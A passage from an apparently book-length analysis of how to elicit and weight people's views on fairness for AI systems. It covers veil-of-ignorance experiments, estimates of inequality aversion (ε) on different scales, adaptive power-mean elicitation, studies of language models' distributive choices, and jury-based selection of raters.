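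Buchak's chooser is behind the veil and could be either person in either event, so she faces four equally likely lives. She weights them 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from worst to best. P then scores 31 and Q and R each score 30, so she chooses P. But Q is sure to produce a better distribution than P. With the corresponding weights for two people, 3/4 for the worse off and 1/4 for the better off, Q scores 32 in each event and P scores 31. Cat and Dan would also both trade P for R if they judge their own prospects with the same degree of caution, because each would then value R at 32 and P at 31.

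Nebel concludes that the veil gives poor support to the rank-weighted sum. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the argument's earlier assumption that the chooser should reason as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. A developer can avoid Nebel's problem in a game where the harvests are known in advance, but most AI systems have effects that aren't known in advance.

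### The harvesting experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran this kind of procedure in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group with three other players and an AI assistant, and chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible or help the most disadvantaged players. The researchers called the second rule "prioritarian" but defined it as maximising the minimum, so "worst-off rule" is a better name.

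| Study | What was different | Recruited | Odds ratio for the worst-off rule (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat, registered in advance | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game with avatars | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

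The odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the worst-off rule behind the veil divided by the odds among people who knew their field. If 40 per cent of the informed group chose that rule, a ratio of 2.2 would mean about 59 per cent did so behind the veil, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean 86 per cent. The first study's estimate is very imprecise, so the two large studies, with ratios between 2 and 3, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

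In study 5, participants still saw bar charts of the harvests but no description of what each rule was for. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for DeepMind's website, wrote that the preference for helping the disadvantaged appeared in all five versions. The paper itself reports no significant effect of the veil in study 5. With only 196 people in the analysis, the study can't rule out a moderate effect, but it suggests that the word "disadvantaged" contributed to the effect in other versions. A developer who uses this method should try several wordings before treating the answer as a considered choice of principle.

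All five studies recruited UK residents through the same online platform. The bonus for harvesting was at most £1.50, and the researchers paid everyone the maximum in the end. In every study the other players were bots, though only the participants in study 4 knew it. The small stakes may be the least serious of these limits. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) compared an unpaid survey about fairness with a high-stakes experiment and found nearly identical results, though it did not test the veil.

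### Whether people stand by their choice

The follow-up question is most revealing when a participant's new field gives her a selfish reason to change her mind. In study 2, among people who had chosen the worst-off rule but would now gain from the rule of collecting the most trees, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people in the reverse position, the figures were only 29 and 33 per cent. The veil therefore seems to have produced more lasting support for the worst-off rule, but not for the alternative.

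The gap between 66 and 30 per cent probably overstates how much the veil strengthened people's commitment. The informed participants in this comparison had been in poor fields when they chose to help poor fields, so many were presumably following their interests, and they did so again when their interests changed. Participants behind the veil could not choose on that basis, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people in each group. The second choice was also hypothetical, so keeping the rule cost nobody any money. Weidinger and colleagues found a similar difference between veiled and informed participants in studies 1 and 3, but no significant difference in studies 4 and 5.

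### Fairness or caution

People behind the veil might help the poorest fields because they think it fair, or because they are afraid of ending up in one. Weidinger and colleagues had raters mark which participants' explanations appealed to fairness or equality, without telling the raters who had been behind the veil. In study 1, these appeals accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of fit. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent, and two measures of political orientation for 2.5 and 1.0 per cent. Participants who mentioned fairness were more likely to stand by their choice later.

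These percentages are not an equal comparison, because the explanation a person gives just after making a choice will naturally fit that choice better than her answers to a general questionnaire about risk. It is also natural to describe a rule for helping the disadvantaged as fair, whatever the reason for choosing it. Study 4 further complicates the fairness explanation. Participants knew there were no other people to be fair to, yet the veil still made them more likely to choose the worst-off rule. They may have been protecting themselves, or acting fairly out of habit even though no one else was affected.

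*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (Heufer, Shachat and Xu, 2025) separates the two motives more cleanly. Participants faced pairs of problems with the same options and the same odds for their own wealth. In one problem they chose an investment portfolio that affected nobody else, and in the other they chose how to distribute wealth in a group without knowing which share would be theirs. A person who cares only about risk should choose the same option both times, so any difference reveals a taste for equity or for total wealth. Participants fell into distinct types, and a person's type did not depend on their attitude to risk. A developer could easily add a portfolio question of this kind to the harvesting task.

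The veil doesn't always lead people to favour the worst off. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that it led to more utilitarian choices in several dilemmas, including one about policy for self-driving cars. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang et al., 2020) reports two experiments, with 414 and 1,276 people, on who should get a scarce ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the young, but this reversed when they had to imagine not knowing their own age.

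These results can fit with the harvesting studies. If either one person or five people must die, the worst-off person is dead in both cases, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either outcome, while saving the five gives someone behind the veil a better chance of survival. In the harvest, maximin and the maximising rule recommend different choices. The veil weakened self-interest in both sets of experiments, but the rule people then favoured depended on the choice they faced, so a developer can't assume that a finding about harvests will carry over to medical advice or content moderation.

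### Adding a guaranteed minimum

The harvesting studies offered only two rules, but people given a longer list often choose a third kind. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments in which students in Canada, the United States and Poland considered four rules for distributing income. The students read about the rules, passed a test and, in most versions, tried the rules out for small payments. They then discussed in groups of five which rule to adopt. If a group agreed unanimously, its rule determined the set of incomes from which each member drew one at random.

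One of their practice problems shows how the rules differ. The averages below assume that the five income classes are the same size.

| Distribution | Incomes, lowest to highest ($ thousands) | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 13, 24, 27, 32 | 21.6 | Highest average |
| 2 | 13, 17, 20, 22, 28 | 20.0 | Highest average with a gap of at most 15 |
| 3 | 14, 16, 21, 24, 31 | 21.2 | Highest average with a floor of 14 |
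| 4 | 15, 16, 19, 20, 21 | 18.2 | Highest floor |

Moving from the first distribution to the third raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving on to the fourth raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by $3,000.

About three in four of the 81 groups that reached a decision chose to maximise the average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten chose to maximise the average alone, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Participants worried about people going hungry, but they also wanted to reward work and leave room for high earnings. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare's comparison with fire insurance. People insure their houses to rule out a calamity, which doesn't commit them to making the worst outcome as good as possible.

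So the two rules in the harvesting studies are versions of the two that only 11 of the 81 groups chose. A participant who wanted a guaranteed minimum could not choose one, and may have picked the worst-off rule as the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues themselves recommend testing such hybrid rules. In a voting experiment reported in *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) likewise found that people generally accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor.

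A floor rule doesn't correspond to any single value of the priority parameter ε, because it gives absolute priority to bringing everyone up to the floor and no priority to anyone after that. Someone also has to set the floor and decide what should happen when there isn't enough for everyone to reach it. Groups that agreed on the rule still differed about where to set the floor. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year in the three North American locations and about $19,700 in Poland.

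Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026), in *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, suggest an answer to the second question. They model a person i who cares about her own income and about other people's shortfalls below a threshold t:

U = a·xᵢ − b·Σ max(t − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is her own income, xⱼ is the income of each other person, and a and b are the weights she gives to the two concerns. One person who is €100 short then counts the same as ten people who are €10 short, whereas under maximin the person who is €100 short would come first. In five experiments with 446 people in Germany and Georgia, participants chose between ways of dividing money among themselves and four others. In the basic set of five choices, 34 per cent chose in line with this motive at least once, and 9 per cent did so consistently. Those who cared about needs tended to reduce the total shortfall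 rather than the number of people below the threshold. This is much weaker support for a minimum than in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, but these participants chose without a veil, so they knew their positions and could keep money for themselves.

For AI judgments, a developer could offer a rule such as "make as few mistakes as possible overall, as long as you miss no more than one in ten of the threats against any group". Before learning which group they would belong to, participants could choose between this rule, a rule based only on the average, and a rule that puts the worst-off group first.

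### What the veil leaves in place

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results from Poland, Canada and the United States suggest that people in different countries might choose similar rules, though all the participants were students. However, in a more recent experiment without a veil (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024), students at elite universities decided whether to redistribute pay between two workers, and those in China left the pay unchanged more often than those in France. The harvesting results come from a single country, so a company with users in many countries should not treat them as evidence of a worldwide preference for the worst-off rule.

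Even a well-designed veil of ignorance can fail if people's positions depend partly on skill, because they may expect to do well and choose accordingly. Baumann and Liu (2024), in *Overconfidence behind the veil of ignorance*, registered an experiment on this problem with a planned 1,200 participants. In it, quiz performance affects who becomes a high earner. Assigning positions by lottery avoids the problem. The designer also has to keep the participant's own outcome at stake, since Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that people choose differently behind a veil than as outside planners.

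Disagreement about values is a harder problem. In Rawls's thought experiment, people don't know their religion, moral beliefs or idea of a good life, whereas people in a laboratory know everything about themselves except which field is theirs. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a wealthy person who reasons behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person. It suggests that a language model has no such biography to set aside, but adds that the model still depends on human culture through its data.

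Reflection behind a veil may even sharpen such disagreements. In *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, Kurschilgen asked some participants in a laboratory experiment to state their moral views behind a veil. This made them less selfish, but it also moved their judgments of fairness further apart, in line with the ideals they already held. Carla, the rater in the earlier example who opposes any removal of political speech, has nothing to gain from her view, so she would presumably hold it just as firmly if she didn't know whether her own shop was on the list.

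The veil also has a drawback when the question is whether something is harmful. *Justice After Identity* notes that people's social identities can reveal harms that are invisible from an abstract standpoint. A member of the minority who forgot who she was would lose the knowledge that gave the company a reason to ask her about the post. A developer would do better to use the veil for choosing how to count people's judgments, and to let raters draw on everything they know about themselves when making them.

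## Measuring how much priority people give to the worse off

Someone who chooses a prioritarian rule, behind a veil or not, still has to decide how strong the priority should be. A developer who adopts the Atkinson formula, for example, has to choose a value for ε. In Parfit's case of the two children, the city was the better choice only if ε was above about 1.9. To estimate ε, economists ask people to choose between helping someone badly off and producing a larger benefit for someone better off, and vary the amounts until the respondent's choice changes. They then solve the formula for the value of ε that makes the two options equally good at that point.

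### Transfers that lose money on the way

In a leaky-bucket question, respondents say whether a transfer from rich to poor is still worth making when some of the money is lost on the way. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, put such questions to a representative sample of Finns. Schokkaert and Tarroux reproduce the wording of one version, in which the government raises taxes on people with more than €3,300 a month and spends the money on people with less than €800. Only €25 of every €100 reaches the poor, because high earners respond by working less and administration costs money.

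Under the Atkinson formula, a euro does (3,300/800)^ε times as much good in the poorer group as in the richer one. With ε = 1, that is about four times as much, so the reform breaks even when €24 of every €100 reaches the poorer group. A respondent who accepts the reform when €25 arrives therefore has an ε of about 1 or more. With ε = 0.5, about €49 would have to arrive. Most respondents rejected the version set at ε = 0.5, so the median is below 0.5.

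The same survey asked people to choose between two outcomes of a wage negotiation. In one, a low earner gets €1,570 a month, an average earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480. In the other, they get €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190. Pirttilä and Uusitalo chose these figures so that someone with ε = 1 would be indifferent, and wrote other versions for values up to 3. In each version, most respondents chose the more equal outcome, which puts the median ε above 3. But someone with ε = 3 should also accept a leaky bucket that delivers only €1.40 of every €100, and the Finnish public had rejected one that delivered about half.

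Schokkaert and Tarroux report similar gaps in other studies and discuss several explanations. A tax takes away income people already have, whereas a wage negotiation divides income that no one has received yet. The tax question also mentions work effort, which may remind respondents of their belief that effort should be rewarded, and some may not trust the government with the money. An estimate of ε from either question will therefore partly reflect opinions about taxes or wages. Pirttilä and Uusitalo still found that both measures predicted people's views on tax rates and unemployment benefits, so the answers are not just noise.

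One way to reduce the gap is to show respondents the same choice both as a transfer of money and as the final incomes it would produce. In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) preregistered an experiment in which 2,000 Americans would move real money between recipients with different incomes. Some participants would also have to choose between the resulting final incomes, and could continue only if their two answers agreed.

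### Two health programmes

Health economists more often use a benefit trade-off, in which the respondent chooses between two programmes that help everyone, but by different amounts. *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) used this format with a representative panel of Dutch adults. The study measured life expectancy, counting a year in poor health as less than a full year. The better-off group started at 74 years and the worse-off group at 62.

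Each participant answers seven questions, each a choice between two programmes. Programme A always adds 7 years for the better off and 3 for the worse off. Programme B always adds 3 years for the better off, but its benefit to the worse off falls from 8 years in the first question to 2 in the last. Most people who care about inequality choose B at first and switch to A when B becomes too wasteful.

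| Last question in which B wins | B's gain for the worse off | B's total gain (A's is 10) | Implied ε | Weight on the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | −0.73 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | None fits | – |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | None fits | – |

The median participant chose B four times, then switched to A when B's gain for the worse off fell from 5 years to 4. The researchers therefore assume that she would be indifferent at 4.5 years. At that point, A leaves the groups at 81 and 65 years and B leaves them at 77 and 66.5. The formula ranks these equally when ε is 5.36. With that value, a small gain for the worse-off group at the starting levels counts (74/62)^5.36, or about 2.6, times as much as the same gain for the better-off group. About 89 per cent of participants in the main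 analysis were willing to give up some total health for a more equal distribution.

No value of ε fits people who still choose B in the sixth question, where the better off lose four years under B and the worse off gain nothing. In the seventh question, both groups do worse under B than under A. About 14 per cent of the participants gave answers that no value of ε fits, so some people do support levelling down. A developer who uses the Atkinson formula has to leave these people out or misrepresent them.

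Careless answers are a larger problem. Of the 1,101 people who completed the survey, only 472 entered the main analysis. The others failed tests of comprehension or graph reading, finished in under five minutes, contradicted themselves, or gave answers that fit none of the recognised patterns. Among people with low-quality responses that the researchers could classify, about 20 per cent chose B every time and 18 per cent chose A every time, compared with 5 and 1 per cent of people with high-quality responses. Many of the apparent extremists were therefore probably just clicking the same button. But the people who failed the checks tended to be older, poorer and less educated, so excluding them can leave the worse off underrepresented. Robson and colleagues reweighted the remaining sample by age, sex and education, but this can't restore the opinions of the people they excluded.

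Slejko, Ricci and colleagues ran a similar survey for *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (2025). Of the 2,064 complete responses, 774 fitted no recognised pattern. The median ε among the rest was 12.12, with a weight of 6.7 on the worse-off group. Black respondents and people with lower incomes gave somewhat more priority to that group. Robson and colleagues list medians of 10.95 in England, 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia, and 3.52 in a Norwegian study that did not identify the groups by income. They warn against attributing these differences to national character, because the studies also differed in wording, sampling and how strictly they excluded poor responses.

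### The same gain at different levels

A simpler method is to ask people directly how much a fixed improvement matters depending on how well off someone already is. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) report using this method in August 2025 with a representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how the population's answers were distributed. They were then told to suppose that moving someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units, and asked to give each higher step a value between 0 and 100.

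| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The median respondent thus valued a rise from 2 to 3 about twice as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Under the Atkinson formula, the ratio of the two values should be (9/2)^ε, so

ε = ln(100/49) / ln(9/2) = 0.713 / 1.504 ≈ 0.47

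Layard and Oparina fitted the formula to all the answers that respondents chose freely and got 0.48. At the median values, raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3 is worth 100,000 units and raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9 is worth 75,000, so the first is better.

The estimate depends on how well respondents understood the task. About 21 per cent said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers gave an ε of −0.10. Answers from those who said the questions made complete sense gave 0.61. Confused respondents tended to enter the same number for every step, which looks like indifference to inequality, so Layard and Oparina think the estimate of 0.48 may be too low. On the other hand, respondents could not value a higher step above the 100 units for the lowest one, so those who wanted to favour the happy could not fully express that preference.

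ε also varied with respondents' life satisfaction and age. It was 0.53 among people who rated their life satisfaction at 7 and 0.14 among those who rated it at 10. It was 0.55 among respondents under 35 and 0.36 among those over 54. A company that took its value of ε from unusually satisfied raters would give dissatisfied people less priority than the public wants.

Layard and Oparina compare their result with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, their answers imply that a rise from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and 13, depending on how one combines them. This corresponds to an ε of roughly 1.8 to 3.3 in the Atkinson formula. Gambles also measure how cautious people are about their own lives, so the higher figure need not reflect more concern for others.

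### Why a value cannot move between scales

The Dutch estimate of ε is 11 times the British one, yet the two median respondents gave fairly similar weights. The Dutch respondent valued a gain for the worse-off group 2.6 times as much as one for the better-off group, and the British respondent valued the lowest step about twice as much as the highest. The estimates differ so much because the formula raises the ratio between levels to the power ε. The British scale runs from 2 to 9, a ratio of 4.5, while the Dutch groups are at 62 and 74 years, a ratio of 1.19, which needs a much larger exponent to produce a substantial weight.

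| Scale | Ratio of levels | Weight with ε = 0.48 | Weight with ε = 5.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 2 and 9 | 4.5 | 2.1 | about 3,200 |
| Healthy life expectancy, 62 and 74 years | 1.19 | 1.09 | 2.6 |

A developer who applied the health survey's 5.36 to life satisfaction would value one point for a person at 2 as highly as one point for each of 3,200 people at 9. A developer who applied the 0.48 from life satisfaction to health would almost erase the priority that Dutch respondents gave to people with shorter lives.

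The problem can arise even with a single kind of measurement. Converting years to months doesn't change ε, because the ratio stays the same, but moving the zero point does, as it did in Parfit's case. If the Dutch researchers had counted only years after the age of 50, the groups would have stood at 12 and 24, and a weight of 2.6 would have required an ε of only about 1.4. Small differences in the starting levels also change ε. Someone who chose B five times and then A twice has an ε of 10.95 in the Dutch survey but 12.12 in the American one, where the groups start at 59 and 69 years. The median American and English respondents apparently gave the same answers, although the published values of ε differ.

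For these reasons, a developer should elicit ε on the scale the system will use and over the range of levels it will encounter. Developers can safely reuse a published value only together with the scale, zero point and question used to elicit it.

| Question | Scale | Median ε |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky bucket (Pirttilä and Uusitalo) | Income, Finland | Below 0.5 |
| Choice between distributions (Pirttilä and Uusitalo) | Income, Finland | Above 3 |
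| Equal gains (Layard and Oparina) | Life satisfaction, UK | 0.48 |
| Benefit trade-off (Robson and colleagues) | Healthy life expectancy, Netherlands | 5.36 |
| Benefit trade-off (Slejko and colleagues) | Healthy life expectancy, United States | 12.12 |

The first two rows come from the same population and the same kind of income, so differences of scale can't explain the gap between them. Most of that gap comes from the wording.

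### Whether people accept the formula

These methods often produce a value of ε for people who would reject the formula that uses it. The Atkinson formula satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle about transfers from richer to poorer people whenever ε is above 0. Schokkaert and Tarroux review surveys and laboratory experiments and find that a large share of subjects reject that principle.

The best-known test comes from the economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell. They asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel which of two lists of incomes would make a community better off:

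A = (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)

B = (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

The principle favours B because B moves one unit from the third person to the second. Only 47 per cent of the students' answers agreed with the principle, and only 33 per cent did when the researchers stated it in words. Few students wanted to change their first answer after reading the statement. Almost all the students approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. Many seem to have disliked B because it leaves the poorest person further behind the second poorest. In a later experiment with real payments in Hannover, about 60 per cent of the relevant choices were consistent with the principle.

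These students judged incomes, not well-being. If falling further behind makes the poorest person feel worse, B lowers her well-being, and someone who rejects B may still accept the principle for well-being itself. But a student who worries about that gap is also considering someone whose income the transfer doesn't change, which conflicts with Separability. A rank-weighted sum would not explain rejecting B, since it also ranks B higher.

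Almost everyone cares about the source of an inequality. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a near consensus that society should reward effort and compensate people for bad luck, though people disagree about what counts as effort and what counts as luck. The Atkinson formula uses only how much each person has, not why they have it. If a survey describes a group as "worse off" without saying why, each respondent has to guess, and the estimate of ε will partly reflect those guesses. Respondents can also hold different beliefs about the facts. East Germans appeared to want more redistribution than West Germans, but a study that asked both groups what wages they thought people actually earned found that they considered the same amount of inequality right. The East Germans perceived more existing inequality.

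Veil and planner choices also differ in how often they follow the Pigou–Dalton principle. In an experiment with the incomes of five regions, students generally followed it more often as outside observers than when they imagined being assigned to one of the regions at random. In another study, only 10 to 13 per cent of students respected the axioms of expected utility, on which Harsanyi's argument depends. A developer therefore shouldn't use a figure from a veil experiment, such as the harvesting studies by Weidinger and colleagues, as the ε that people would choose for others. A developer who wants raters to judge as planners should ask them to choose for other people.

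### Judgments on particular cases

One can ask who should get a kidney instead of asking about groups and averages. Suppose patient A would live 2 more years without a transplant and 7 with one, while patient B would live 10 years without it and 18 with it. B would gain 8 years and A only 5, but A is much worse off. If remaining years measure how well off the patients are, giving A the kidney scores higher on the Atkinson formula when ε is above about 0.4. Asking about similar pairs with other numbers would narrow down the respondent's ε further.

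The inference works only if the respondent is thinking about remaining years in that way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about such choices and asked them to explain their reasoning. Half of them weighed some patient features nonlinearly, for example by counting a feature only beyond a threshold. Some ignored most of the features to make the task easier, or awarded points and added them up. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Researchers often model such judgments as a fixed weighted sum of features, which would misdescribe the reasoning of many of these people even when it predicted their choices.

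A model can allow for some of this. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, asked 33 online workers to ration cures in an imaginary epidemic. Each answered 20 questions comparing two plans that unfolded over several phases, and a program chose each question to reveal as much as possible given the earlier answers. In the model, a plan earns

w₁ · min(x₁, c₁) + … + wₙ · min(xₙ, cₙ)

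where xᵢ is the share of group i that has received a cure, wᵢ is the priority of the group, and cᵢ is the share at which the respondent thinks the group has had enough. Suppose someone gives elderly people a weight of 3 up to a share of 60 per cent, and gives people who followed the health rules a weight of 2 up to 80 per cent. She will favour the elderly until 60 per cent of them have a cure, and then favour the other group. Her priorities seem to reverse, although the rule behind them has stayed the same. The participants' choices did depend on who had already received cures, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

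The priority people give to the worse off may also depend on how bad things are overall. Chen and colleagues recall a New Orleans hospital cut off by a storm, where staff first favoured the most vulnerable patients and after several days turned to saving as much as they could. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models such preferences mathematically, with concern for the worst off rising with the general level of welfare. For people with these preferences, no single value of ε is right for both an emergency and ordinary times.

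### Choosing each question from the last answer

Fixed lists of questions waste effort, because someone who has already shown strong priority for the worse off learns nothing useful about herself from questions about weak priority, and neither does the researcher. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, use an adaptive search instead. They measure harm, so lower scores are better, and combine the harms s₁ to s_N with known weights a₁ to a_N that add up to 1:

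M = (a₁s₁^p + … + a_N s_N^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average harm, and as p grows it approaches the harm to the person who suffers most. An extra unit of harm counts in proportion to s^(p−1), so p − 1 plays a similar role to ε. They are not interchangeable, because p − 1 applies to levels of harm and ε applies to levels of well-being.

Suppose two people count equally, and the respondent must choose between harms of (6, 2) and (5, 4). The first option has the lower total harm, 8 against 9, and the second has the lower maximum harm, 5 against 6.

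| p | 6^p + 2^p | 5^p + 4^p | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | (6, 2) |
| 2 | 40 | 41 | (6, 2) |
| 2.15 | 51.5 | 51.5 | Equal |
| 3 | 224 | 189 | (5, 4) |

Someone who chooses (6, 2) has a p below about 2.15, and someone who chooses (5, 4) has a p above that. The next question splits the range that remains. For a respondent who chose (5, 4), that question could be (6, 2) against (5.5, 4), where the dividing line is about 3.2. If she prefers (6, 2), her p lies between about 2.15 and 3.2.

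Because every answer removes a large part of the range, the number of questions grows very slowly. For many equally weighted groups, Becquey and colleagues prove that it is proportional to

log( log(p_max / p_min) / δ )

Here p_min and p_max are the ends of the starting range, and δ is the largest error the researcher will tolerate in the combined harm score. They measure the error in the score rather than in p because the difference between p = 1 and p = 2 matters much more than the difference between 50 and 51. Reducing δ to a tenth requires only three or four more questions. In their experiments with language models, a search with δ = 0.0001 took at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25.

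Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and two Llama models on dilemmas about disaster relief, and found that the estimate of p depended on where the search started. When it started at p = 1, all the models ended up close to minimising average harm. When it started from the rule that considers only the greatest harm, they tended to end up closer to that rule. The researchers suspect that the models were following an answer suggested by the first few dilemmas. If so, an estimate such as 1.2 or 18 looks precise but reflects the first question more than the model's values.

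The starting offer can also influence people's answers. In their plan for the transfer experiment, Capozza and Srinivasan start half the participants with an offer of $300 for the poorer recipient at a cost of $700 to the richer one, and the other half with $700 at a cost of $300. They assume that a reported switching point is a weighted average of the starting offer and the person's true switching point, estimate the weights from the difference between the two halves, and remove the starting offer's influence. If the starting offer had a weight of 20 per cent, someone who started at $700 and reported $600 would have a true switching point of $575. Running the same search from both ends requires a developer to ask twice as many questions, but it reveals an error that asking more questions from the same end would not.

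A plain bisecting search also cannot recover from a mistake. Someone with a p of 3 who accidentally chooses (6, 2) in the first question will see only questions about values below 2.15 after that. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, instead fit a power mean to a whole set of past comparisons. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially, even when some of the comparisons are wrong. A developer could use this method to infer the ε implicit in an organisation's earlier decisions, if someone has recorded how each option would have affected each person.

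### Distributive choices by language models

A developer may be tempted to question language models instead of people because it is much cheaper. But tests of how the models distribute things contradict each other. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out work to 12 smaller AI systems of unequal ability. Giving every task to the ablest system produces the highest return, while spreading the tasks out produces the most equality. Most models accepted severe inequality for the sake of productivity, so Shi and colleagues conclude that most are utilitarian by default.

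Their own figures make that label doubtful. They measure equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means everyone gets the same number of tasks.

| Allocator | Equality | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 models | 0.42 to 0.64 | 35 to 69 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| Always one of the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122 |
| Always whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 |

A competent utilitarian would have come much closer to 122. The models gave up a lot of equality for only a modest return, which looks more like poor management than a moral position. Their behaviour was also easy to change. Limits on answer length made their choices less equal, and threats or temptations in the prompt made them more equal.

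In medicine, models have shown the opposite tendency. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases in which two defensible decisions conflicted. The models mostly favoured justice over the patient's benefit or wishes. They usually interpreted justice as equal shares of resources, even when some patients needed far more help, which is egalitarian about resources but hardly prioritarian. The models gave more weight to the patient's benefit when the decision-maker was a clinician instead of a committee, and to the patient's wishes when it was the patient.

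Results can also depend on whether a model has to work out an answer or choose one from a menu. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. When the models had to work out a division themselves, they rarely produced the one with the least inequality, which people often prefer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked that division when they chose from a menu. These two models may have favoured equality all along but failed to find the division that achieved it, so a test that requires calculation can make a model seem less concerned with equality than it is.

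One response to such contradictions is to combine many tests. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 15 kinds of choice task, including dividing budgets between oneself and others, because no single task can identify every preference. It fits one model of preferences to all the answers and compares the result with how the same language models behave in strategic games.

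Direct comparisons with people give little reason to substitute models for human raters. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about whether their own share of a pirate treasure was acceptable. The models agreed with the person who had answered the same questions 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and the newest, GPT-5.6-Terra, agreed less often than the small model Phi-4. The models generally applied stricter standards of fairness than people did, yet they almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate but leave themselves worse off, which people sometimes did. Training two of the models on the human answers brought uneven gains, mostly because the models learned to repeat the most common human answer. A developer who used them in place of human raters would lose the minority's answers and so could not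 weight them.

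## Choosing whose judgments to collect

A weighting rule can use only the answers that were collected. Suppose a company asks five randomly chosen raters about each post. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the pool, 59 per cent of the posts will get no rater from the minority, and fewer than 1 per cent will get three or more. The company can change this by recruiting different people, or by collecting more labels from some people than from others, where a label is one rater's answer about one item.

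### Juries of simulated raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to change who decides without recruiting anyone new. The method needs a dataset that records who gave each answer. The paper used 107,620 social media comments, each scored from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five of 17,280 raters. When any score of 1 or more counted as "toxic", the raters disagreed with one another 36 per cent of the time.

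The developer first trains a model to predict how each rater would score a comment that nobody has rated. The model combines information about the text, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater herself. The group information helps because most raters have scored only about 20 comments. Including information about the individual lets the model predict different scores for members of the same groups.

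The developer then describes a jury, for example twelve seats with four reserved for women. The program draws raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages. It also shows how often another jury fitting the description would reach a different verdict, and which small change to the seats would reverse the result. The description can depend on the comment being judged, so that a comment about a religion gets more jurors of that religion.

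Seats on a jury work like weights. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 80 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of the others judged the post harmful. Each seat that moves from the majority to the minority raises the expected share of "harmful" votes by 5 percentage points. For that share to pass 50 per cent, the minority needs seven of the twelve seats, which gives each of its members about 12.6 times the weight of each other rater. Even then, if the predictions are right, only about half of the possible juries have a majority for "harmful", and another 35 per cent are tied. With eight seats for the minority, 75 per cent of juries find the post harmful.

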